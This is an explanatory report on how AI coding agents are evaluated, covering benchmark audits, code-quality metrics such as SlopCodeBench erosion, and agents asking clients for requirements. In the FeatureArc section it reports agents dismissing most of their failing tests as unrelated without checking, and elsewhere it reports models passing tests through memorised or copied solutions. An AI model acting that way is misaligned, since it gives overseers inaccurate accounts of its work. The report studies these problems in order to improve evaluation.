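*PatchBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3 percent of the tasks in an existing benchmark that accepts a patch if one crashing input no longer crashes the program. On PatchBench's own tasks, the same setup stopped the crash 97.2 percent of the time but fully solved only 59.2 percent, according to a summary of the paper. A full solution also had to pass further security checks and any unit tests, and produce the right values. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 stopped the crash 97.7 percent of the time and fully solved 56.8 percent.

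A good patch can fail the developers' test because the test may require behaviour that the bug report never mentioned. In the PHP case, an agent could have found the rule about mixed endpoints in the manual, but other rules may be known only to the maintainers. Le and colleagues accept that some of the tests may be too narrow. A test can also fail for a mechanical reason. In the web framework Fiber, an agent fixed the bug correctly and updated a test file, but the developers' test changed the same lines, so the benchmark could not add it and recorded a failure. In one full run, collisions like this affected about 32 percent of cases. The researchers now restore the test files before adding the developers' version.

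They call a fix that silences the crash but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the remaining flaw. That is true if the flaw remains, but PHP's defensive patch, as they describe it, does protect the dangerous line, and someone whose server is under attack might gladly give up mixed endpoints for a week. Still, the person applying the patch should know which kind of fix it is, and they can't learn that from the crash test alone. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* advises buyers of such tools to ask whether the vendor's score also includes the maintainers' tests.

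### What maintainers overlook

Maintainers also accept changes that don't have the claimed effect. *Merged, Not Measured* timed 30 merged fixes that agents had written to make programs faster. Nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower. Of the 28 fixes whose tests the researchers could assess, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code. A maintainer can see from reading a patch that it duplicates an existing function, but usually has to run it to find out how fast it is.

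Some merged changes may have had no human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests have no record of one. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests, found that some rejections stemmed from how a project works and others had no recorded reason. It also found that some merged pull requests included a reviewer's own changes. Merge rates from live projects are therefore a weaker measure of the quality of agents' code than a review like METR's, in which somebody had to read every patch and give a reason for each rejection.

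METR expects that maintainers could change what they ask for as agents write and review more of the code. For example, if maintainers stopped caring about duplicated functions because an agent could update every copy, they would accept more of the patches that pass the tests, even if the patches were no better.

For now, review by maintainers adds the judgement of people who will have to work with the code afterwards, which tests rarely provide. A firm that orders software but employs no programmers has nobody in that position, so it would have to hire a reviewer or find out which of a reviewer's demands it can write down and test.

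## Maintainability when agents keep extending their own code

Maintainability is one of the hardest reviewer demands to turn into an acceptance test. It concerns how much work future changes will take, and nobody has asked for those changes yet when the software is accepted.

Adding the date of birth to the matching rule takes twelve edits in the duplicate finder, because the code contains twelve copies of the rule. A version with identical output that keeps the rule in one shared function needs only one edit. If a programmer has a 98 percent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 percent.

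The better structure depends on the change. If the firm wants a looser rule only in the monthly report, the version with twelve copies needs just one edit, while in the other version a programmer first has to separate the report from the shared function. To test maintainability directly, somebody has to choose future changes and keep them from the developer until the first version is finished.

### How SlopCodeBench measures decline

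*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) did this for coding agents. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight steps, for a total of 196 steps. At each step the agent receives a description of what the program must now do and the code it wrote in the previous step, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The descriptions cover only what a user can observe, so the agent decides how to organise the code.

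One problem is to build a tool for searching source code. The first version handles Python files and simple text matching. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, patterns that match code structure, automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version can still pass the first tests, but it has much more to rewrite when later steps add other languages.

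The benchmark has two measures of quality, and neither depends on whether the program works. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complex functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and rises by one with each simple decision, such as an "if". Each function f has a mass that depends on its complexity and its lines of code (SLOC):

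mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a cyclomatic complexity (CC) above 10, divided by the mass of all functions, where a function's mass is its CC times the square root of its line count. For example, a program might have one function of 100 lines with a CC of 12, and ten functions of 16 lines with a CC of 3. The large function has a mass of 12 × 10 = 120. The small ones have a mass of 3 × 4 = 12 each, or 120 together, so erosion is 0.5. If an agent adds eight decisions to the large function, which grows to 144 lines, its mass becomes 20 × 12 = 240 and erosion rises to 0.67. If the agent instead puts the eight decisions into four new functions like the existing small ones, erosion falls to 0.42.

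Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate the structure of other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. The twelve copies of the matching rule would raise verbosity if they shared the same structure, but they would not necessarily affect erosion.

### Results by model and the comparison with human code

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. For eight of them, the table shows the share of steps at which the program passed every test, including those from earlier steps, and the share at which it passed the core tests. Core tests check only behaviour that the description states or shows.

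| Model | All tests | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
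| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 perform almost the same on the core tests, so a buyer who ran only those tests would miss the large difference in erosion between their code. Erosion fell with each newer OpenAI model in the table and rose slightly with each newer Claude model, so newer models do not always write better-structured code.

Erosion increased during 77 percent of the runs and verbosity during 75.5 percent. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps. The first version used a standard library to read the user's options, but the last used its own loop, with a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

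Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 Python projects on GitHub. The human projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, about half the agents' averages of 0.68 and 0.44. Small hobby projects scored much like famous ones, so well-run projects in the human sample don't fully explain the difference. But the people and the agents were solving different problems, and a fair comparison would need human programmers to work through the same 196 steps as the agents.

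The comparison of speed is weaker because the steps are different. Erosion rose by 0.026 per step for agents and by a median of 0.005 for the human projects. But an agent's step is a new feature, while a human project's step is the gap between two randomly sampled changes, which could contain a small correction or years of work. The size of the difference in pace is therefore uncertain. Human code also gets worse, with verbosity rising in 68 percent of the human projects, not far below the agents' figure.

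### Whether quality instructions slowed the decline

Orlanski and colleagues then tried prompts about code quality on three OpenAI models. One prompt listed habits to avoid, such as huge functions, long chains of conditions and variables used only once. With this prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and GPT-5.4's from 0.51 to 0.28, both below the human average. Another prompt, which told the agent to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards, helped less.

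The instructions made the code better from the start but generally did not stop it from getting worse. Quality still declined by an average of 1.3 percentage points per step, and only GPT-5.4 with the list of bad habits ended with better code than it began with. The initial improvement is still worth having, because at that pace GPT-5.5's code would take about 20 more steps to lose the improvement from the list.

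The list included several of the patterns that the benchmark counts, just as one BaxBench prompt included the weaknesses that its tests check for, so the gain may be smaller for faults that weren't listed. GPT-5.5 passed every test at only 18 steps with the list, compared with 29 without it, though each figure comes from a single run. Across the three models and both prompts, the cost per step rose by an average of 12.1 percent with the instructions.

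### Building on errors the agent has not noticed

A later change can also fail because the code it builds on is wrong, even if that code is tidy. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *FEATUREARC*, using 73 features that developers had built in two to ten stages in real projects. Ten agents each received the specification for one stage at a time and carried their code and conversation from one stage to the next. Hidden tests checked each stage, but nobody told the agents the results or undid a failed stage.

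The agents passed 62.7 percent of first stages, but only 28.5 percent of the finished features worked as a whole. Even the best, Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 83.6 to 49.3 percent. Agents met a stage's new requirements 70.2 percent of the time when the previous stage had passed, but only 22.6 percent of the time when it had failed.

Some of that gap could arise because hard features cause failures at every stage, but the rates were still 72.6 and 29.0 percent when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature. The gap also appeared for each agent separately, so differences in ability between agents don't fully explain it. The agents' work records provide further evidence that inherited code plays a role, since earlier defects caused or contributed to 72.9 percent of the failures in later stages.

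Agents never noticed the earlier error in 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failure. This figure is based on labels that three language models assigned to the records, and a researcher who checked 60 of the labels agreed with 56. Agents repaired the error in 34 of the 50 cases where they noticed one, so detection was the main problem.

The agents' own tests often passed when the code did not meet the requirements. Of the stages that followed a failed stage, 713 ended with the agent's tests passing, but only 24.5 percent of these met the new requirements. When their tests failed, agents dismissed 321 of 367 failures as unrelated to their changes or older than them. They had first run the test on the code from before the stage in only 23 cases.

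Agents seldom damaged the project's existing functions, doing so in only 3.3 percent of the runs that ended with a working new feature. Most of the harm came from agents continuing after an undetected error. A customer could prevent this by running acceptance tests after every stage and reporting failures to the agent.

### What rules and indexes can detect

Acceptance tests for each stage would not reveal twelve copies of a rule, so researchers have also tried to score code quality automatically. In *SWE-NFI*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 188 tasks that asked them to improve existing Python code without changing its behaviour. They wrote 92 rules that a program can check: 25 on coding style, 22 on the use of libraries, 19 on documentation, 14 on logic and 12 on error handling. An agent's score is the share of rules in the task's category that the code satisfies afterwards,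 minus the share that it satisfied before.

An agent could satisfy a limit on function length by deleting half of a function. The benchmark therefore first checks that the new code preserves certain properties of the old, and scores only code that passes. Claude Code did best, with 70.0 percent of its valid outputs passing. The pass rate depended heavily on the agent program. With GPT-4.1, 66.3 percent of valid outputs passed in Aider and 4.8 percent in mini-SWE-agent.

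The rules detect form better than meaning. One requires function names in lower case with underscores, which `do_stuff` satisfies as well as `find_duplicate_customers`. Others can detect a missing function description but not a false one. The limit on cyclomatic complexity is 10, so reducing a function's complexity from 40 to 11 gets no credit, while reducing it from 11 to 10 gets full credit. None of the five categories, as Xue and colleagues define them, covers how a program is divided into parts.

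The rules may miss a lot, judging from how the benchmark was built. Xue and colleagues searched merged pull requests for such improvements by keyword and scored 226,955 changes to individual files. The score rose for 6,775, fell for 7,566 and stayed the same for nearly all the rest. The keywords probably caught many irrelevant changes, but if the rules captured most of what developers mean by an improvement, rises would probably outnumber falls.

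Xue and colleagues emphasise that every agent improved logic less than the human developers did, with average gains of 0.0 to 1.3 percentage points compared with 1.5. But the difference between 1.3 and 1.5 is weak evidence about who writes better logic. Each of the 14 logic rules is worth 7.1 points, so the human gain was about a fifth of a rule per task. The researchers also kept only tasks where the human change raised the score, which favours the humans.

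An index goes further and reduces structure to one number. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, had 16 models write whole applications modelled on 38 existing projects. They scored maintainability with the Maintainability Index, which a program calculates from the code without running it. If g is the index of the model's code and b that of the original project, the score is:

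M = (g/b) / (1 + g/b)

Code that matches the original scores 50 percent for maintainability, so 50 percent is not a poor mark, and no code can reach 100. Maintainability makes up 36 percent of the overall quality score, so an exact copy of the original project would score only 82 percent overall.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, scored 36.9 percent for maintainability and GPT-5.2 scored 33.9 percent, although GPT-5.2 passed far more functional tests (41.8 percent compared with 29.8 percent). One possible reason is that programs with missing features are shorter and simpler. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the maintainability index does not measure how good the names are or how clear the architecture is, but they use it because it is easy to compute and repeatable.

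Some measures match human judgement more closely. CodeHealth, a commercial score from 1 to 10, is based on the number and severity of known structural faults, such as deeply nested logic and duplicated code. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) reports that an earlier study by the same researchers found CodeHealth matched human judgements of maintainability better than both competing measures and the average human expert did.

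Such a score can also make a vague request more precise. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) reports that an agent told only to "improve maintainability" mostly made safe, superficial edits. Renaming variables accounted for 41 to 57 percent of them, and CodeHealth rose in fewer than half the runs. Feedback that identified a fault and its location led to more structural changes, which were also more likely to break the program. CodeHealth may undervalue renaming, since a better name can help a reader without changing the structure that the score measures.

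### Does structure matter if agents do the maintenance?

Most of these measures rest on ideas about what human programmers find hard to read. One may object that an agent can read a 240-line function without getting tired and update twelve copies in seconds, so a firm that leaves all maintenance to agents doesn't need to pay for tidy code.

Several results support this objection. In SlopCodeBench, erosion had almost no correlation with the share of tests passed at the next step (−0.018) and only a weak one with that step's cost (0.167). The number of lines of code predicted both better. In FeatureArc, agents whose earlier stages had all passed did not do worse as the feature grew, although the runs that got that far probably had easier tasks or better agents.

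Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, compared Claude Code's performance on two versions of each of six projects. The two versions behaved alike, but one broke many more rules of the code analyser SonarQube. In 660 attempts at 33 tasks, Claude Code succeeded equally often on both versions. On the cleaner code, it used 7 to 8 percent fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, and returned to files it had already edited 34 percent less often. Both researchers work for the company that makes SonarQube, which would have benefited more from a finding that cleaner code raised the success rate.

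Some of the researchers who used the Maintainability Index later tested maintainability more directly. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 sequences of three real changes from Python projects. An agent attempted each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own. Its success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when it started from its own code, and 14.0 points lower if all the earlier tests also had to pass.

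Nearly all of this disadvantage came from errors already in the agents' code. Two thirds of the agents' starting points failed an earlier test. Where the agent's code passed all the earlier tests and did not already contain the next change, the agent did 2.7 points better on its own code than on the developers', with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.1. Any harm from the structure of the agents' code was too small to matter in these cases.

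This is good evidence for small projects and short sequences of changes. Half the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines, and a developer's typical change was 17 lines. In Carlini's 100,000-line project, the agents' new features and fixes often broke existing features, but nobody has established that poor structure was the cause. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found success rates up to 13.1 percent lower when agents built on agents' code, and reports that current measures do not capture this effect.

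For a firm that relies on agents, the evidence for running every earlier test after each change is much stronger than the evidence for enforcing a limit on complexity. Code structure still matters to people. The maintainers in METR's study rejected working patches because the code was poor, and they would have had to maintain it. Even a firm whose agents write all the code may need a person to check whether a failing test really is unrelated to the latest change, and that person has to be able to understand the code.

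## Tests that enforce unstated requirements, and agents that ask

Rerunning every earlier test after each change is useful only if a failed test means that something is wrong. Most of the tests described so far were too weak, so they accepted software that didn't meet somebody's needs. If a test is too strict, an agent can follow its instructions completely and still fail because it left out something nobody mentioned.

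### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in the benchmark that METR used for its comparison with maintainers. OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent).

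In 49 of the 82, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One example is from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code that can also draw diagrams of a program's classes. A user wanted the diagrams to show the types that programmers had noted in their code. The developers' fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests load that function by name, so a solution that draws the right diagram without a function of that name fails with an error.

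In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. A task from SymPy, an algebra library, concerns equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p). Zero is a solution when p divides a, but the library failed to list it. The developers fixed this fault together with two others in the same function, and their tests cover all three, but the task describes only the missing zero. Models often fixed the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

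The figure of 59.4 percent covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited. The 82 problems are 16.4 percent of the full 500, but OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Because the audit looked at problems that a model often fails, it was more likely to find overstrict tests, which cause failures, than weak tests, which cause passes. It also counted tests that could reject a correct solution, whether or not they had done so. METR's maintainers, who looked at rejected patches, rarely found a valid one.

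A model can pass an overstrict test because it has seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which is not explicitly required in the description. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later in 2026 audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 (27.4 percent of the benchmark) broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged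 249 (34.1 percent) broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true figure could be higher.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space but whose hidden test required two, so an agent could pass only by disobeying the instructions.

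Some of the broken tasks have the opposite fault. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, while the agents' review did so for 4.1 percent. The best models pass 80.3 percent of the tasks, so if 30 percent are broken, at least a tenth of all tasks are both broken and passed. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others, since The Decoder reports that some models found the correct solution in a project's change history.

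### Auditing the passes

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for weak tests by re-examining attempts that had passed. Their system, TestJack, has an agent compare each attempt with the task description and write tests for any requirement the attempt may violate. TestJack keeps a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the attempt fails it. A second agent then discards any test of behaviour that the description does not ask for.

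Of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4 percent) failed at least one test that remained after this process. The share was lowest on SWE-bench Verified, at 7.6 percent. It was 29.2 percent on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5 percent on DeepSWE, even though DeepSWE's tests were handwritten to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from old fixes. Language models classify the new tests as fair or unfair, so these figures depend on how those models interpret the descriptions.

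One weak test in SWE-bench Pro concerns the music server Navidrome. The task was to record the image files that belong to each album, and the description requires a new database column for their paths. The benchmark's test checks only that the program detects the file `cover.jpg` when it scans a folder. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that finds the file and refers to the new column, but it omitted the step that creates the column, so the program can't save what it finds. The attempt passed. Some of Navidrome's older tests fail on this version with the error "no such column", but the benchmark does not run them.

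TestJack can only lower a score, because Yao and colleagues assume that a benchmark's own tests never demand more than the description does. Their correction lowers the success rate on SWE-bench Pro from 51.4 to 36.4 percent. But OpenAI's audit shows that the assumption is false for part of that benchmark, so a full correction would also have to restore the attempts that overstrict tests wrongly rejected.

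### When an agent can be blamed

In the Navidrome case, the agent broke a written requirement, so it is fair to count the attempt as a failure. It is harder to say when an agent is at fault for breaking a requirement nobody wrote down. An agent can't be expected to guess every unstated requirement, but it should still be blamed if its program deletes a customer's files, even if the customer never asked for them to be kept.

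Yao and colleagues divide the untested behaviour of a reference solution into three parts: behaviour the description states, which an agent must provide; behaviour the description implies; and incidental choices, such as the name of an internal function, which the agent need not copy. What the description implies depends on the reader's background knowledge. Writers leave out what they expect any reader to infer, as customers do with Kano's "must-be" qualities. If the reader lacks that background, Yao and colleagues consider the description at fault rather than the agent's attempt.

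To decide whether a reader could have inferred a requirement, they use the tested models as the readers. They first take all the models with at least one passing attempt at the task. A model "skips" requirement q if most of its passing attempts fail the new test for q. The share of models that skip it is:

ρ(q) = models that skip q / models with a passing attempt

If the description states q, every attempt that fails the new test counts as a violation, however many models skip q. If q is unstated and ρ(q) is at most ½, TestJack classifies q as inferable, and failing attempts still count as violations. If q is unstated and ρ(q) is above ½, TestJack classifies q as ambiguous and does not count failing attempts as violations.

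Suppose ten models have passing attempts, and three of them skip an unstated requirement. Then ρ(q) = 3/10 = 0.3. Most of the models met the requirement without being told, so TestJack attributes every failure on the test to the attempt, including any occasional failures by the other seven models. If seven models skip it, ρ(q) = 7/10 = 0.7, and TestJack attributes the failures to the description instead. With ten models, the requirement counts as inferable if at most five skip it. The rule counts models instead of attempts so that a model with many repeated runs does not decide the result.

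Under this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have at least one ambiguous requirement. One of them is to add alerts to Updo, a monitoring program. After a set number of successful checks in a row, the program reports that a site has recovered and includes a counter of successful checks. When two successes are needed, the reference solution resets the counter before reporting it, so it reports zero. All seven passing attempts reported two. The task description does not say when to reset the counter, and both answers make sense. In another task, all 30 passing attempts interpreted an undefined setting differently from the reference solution. Yao and colleagues point out that a sentence and an example would have resolved the ambiguity in either case.

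The rule works well here, but it can excuse too much. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may all misread a description in the same way, or may recognise a need and leave it out because hidden tests give no credit for it or because their instructions tell them to change as little as possible. In the password experiments, no student in the 2018 sample protected the passwords unasked, so the same rule would label secure storage "ambiguous" and excuse them all.

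The rule can also attribute too many failures to the models. If most models remember the reference solution from training, as GPT-5.2 seems to have remembered `edit_only`, they will satisfy a requirement that no reader could have inferred. TestJack would then classify the requirement as inferable and count the failures of models that had not seen the solution as their own mistakes. This is more likely on benchmarks built from public code than on DeepSWE, whose developers wrote new tasks. The rule also needs several models to give a meaningful result, and Yao and colleagues had attempts from only one model on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

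Even a perfect version of the rule would show only who is to blame, which matters for comparing models fairly. Anyone deciding whether to accept a program also needs to know if it will do the job. If ten models all wrote the slow duplicate finder because nobody had mentioned the size of the largest branch, none would be at fault, but the clerk would still have to wait for the results.

One way to test whether models recognise a requirement would be to ask them about it separately from the coding. The missing fact about the largest branch needs a different approach, because the agent has to get it from the firm.

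### Asking before writing the code

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both. Its benchmark has 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. Upwork is a freelance marketplace that employs several of the researchers. The coding agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files, and can question a simulated client, a language model that has the complete requirements. A third model checks each of the client's replies for accuracy and completeness before the coding agent sees it.

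When the agent has no more questions, the benchmark copies everything the agent has learned into two separate runs. In the first, the agent writes the software without further help, and acceptance tests check the result. In the second, it answers questions about what the client wants, and a judge compares its answers with reference answers. Separating the runs prevents these questions from revealing requirements to the agent that writes the code.

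The tasks contain 512 requirement units, each with one question and its own acceptance tests. For every task, Li and colleagues wrote a second correct program that worked differently inside and checked that it passed, which gives some protection against overstrict tests. To look for weak tests, they also wrote a program for each task that violated one requirement, and checked that the tests for that requirement rejected it. This second check covered only one requirement per task, or 100 of the 512.

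For two models, they compared three conditions on the same tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the software passed every acceptance test.

| Model | No contact with the client | Agent questions the client | Complete requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Asking closed 62 percent of the gap between the first and last conditions for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52 percent for GLM-5.3 Flash. But the gain may be larger than it would be for a human customer, because some of it probably comes from learning what the acceptance tests expect. The tests depend on how the program starts and what form its input and output take, and an agent that can't ask has to guess whichever of these details the project files omit. If it guesses wrong, the program fails the tests even if it does something useful, much as a program without `get_annotation`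 does.

The remaining gap to the last column shows that agents missed or misunderstood some of what the client could have told them. Even with complete requirements, a quarter or more of the programs failed, so missing information was not the only difficulty. In the main comparison, where agents could question the client, the best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, still failed 33 of the 100 tasks.

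Li and colleagues also compared each answer with the test results for the same requirement. When a model had explained a requirement correctly, its code passed the tests 86.3 to 91.3 percent of the time, depending on the model. When its answer was wrong, the code passed 33.9 to 68.4 percent of the time. For partly correct answers, the pass rate was in between, at 73.0 to 88.2 percent.

This correlation does not show that misunderstanding caused the failures. A complicated refund rule, for example, is harder both to explain and to program, so an agent could get both the explanation and the code wrong even if neither error caused the other. The answers also came from a different run than the code, so the agent that wrote the software may have understood a requirement that its copy explained badly. That could be one reason why a third or more of the requirements with wrong answers still passed.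 The comparison of the three conditions is better evidence that information matters, because the researchers changed what the agent knew and kept the tasks the same.

Even after the client fully disclosed the requirements that the initial request had hidden, the models explained between 2.8 and 6.4 percent of them wrongly. An agent could check for such misunderstandings by restating a requirement in its own words and asking the client to correct it. The simulated client was able to make these corrections.

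Real clients are less helpful than the simulated one, which is given every requirement at the start and has a supervisor to correct its replies. In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69 percent of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. An agent that stops asking before it writes any code could miss those later requirements. Li and colleagues also told the agents to clarify important details, so the results do not measure how often an agent would ask unprompted.

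The benchmark provides less evidence about non-functional requirements, since Li and colleagues say the gaps in such requests are mainly functional requirements and interface details. But asking could also work for some non-functional requirements. If the agent had asked the firm how many customers its largest branch has, somebody could have looked it up, even though nobody had thought to mention it.

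### When the client does not know the answer

Asking works only if the person who has the need can describe it. Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti (2026), in *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce*, describe a case where the person could not. Weber built an exam-marking program without writing any of the code by hand. An AI assistant drafted the requirements, code and tests, and she approved or corrected them. She was also the program's user and the expert on its subject, so there was no separate customer whose needs she could misunderstand.

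On the third day, the assistant built a report for students to use in meetings about their grades. The acceptance criteria called for a checkbox for each marking criterion. The report had the checkboxes and passed its tests, but when Weber saw it she realised that students needed feedback they could read and understand. It took two revisions to replace the scores for each criterion with written explanations.

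The criteria specified a mechanism, the checkboxes, instead of the need for readable feedback. More tests of the checkboxes would not have exposed the mistake, and neither would asking Weber to confirm the criteria, because she had already approved them.

Weber and colleagues therefore distinguish knowable requirements from discoverable ones. People can settle a knowable requirement, such as a data-protection rule or the structure of the stored data, before anyone writes the code. Weber and colleagues recommend writing these requirements down and enforcing them with tests. A discoverable requirement becomes clear only when somebody uses the software, so they recommend building a version, showing it to a person who can judge it and revising it based on the feedback. The two kinds are ends of a scale. For example, the core of the program's compliance rules was knowable, but the screens around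 them still needed trial and error.

AI assistants make the second method more practical because they produce new versions quickly. Each revision of the report took minutes, less time than trying to specify readable feedback in advance. But somebody still has to judge every version. Weber could do so at once because she was the developer, the user and the expert, though even she was judging partly on behalf of the students who would read the report. A firm whose users are busy or far away would wait longer for each verdict.

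Perhaps the need was knowable and nobody asked the right question. "Should each criterion have a checkbox?" invites a yes, while "What should a student understand after reading this?" might have led Weber to ask for explanations on the first day. Nobody can tell from a single case, and Weber and colleagues classified the requirement after seeing the report fail. An agent that asks about a feature's purpose before its details could at least reduce how many needs people have to discover by trial.

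Trying out a prototype also has limits, because it reveals only what goes wrong during the trial. In the same project, changes to one exam appeared in another. Anyone could have stated beforehand that this must not happen, but several hundred tests passed despite the fault before a person noticed it on the screen. Other faults would not be visible there. For example, the clerk would not see that the duplicate finder is slow if they tried it on only a few records.
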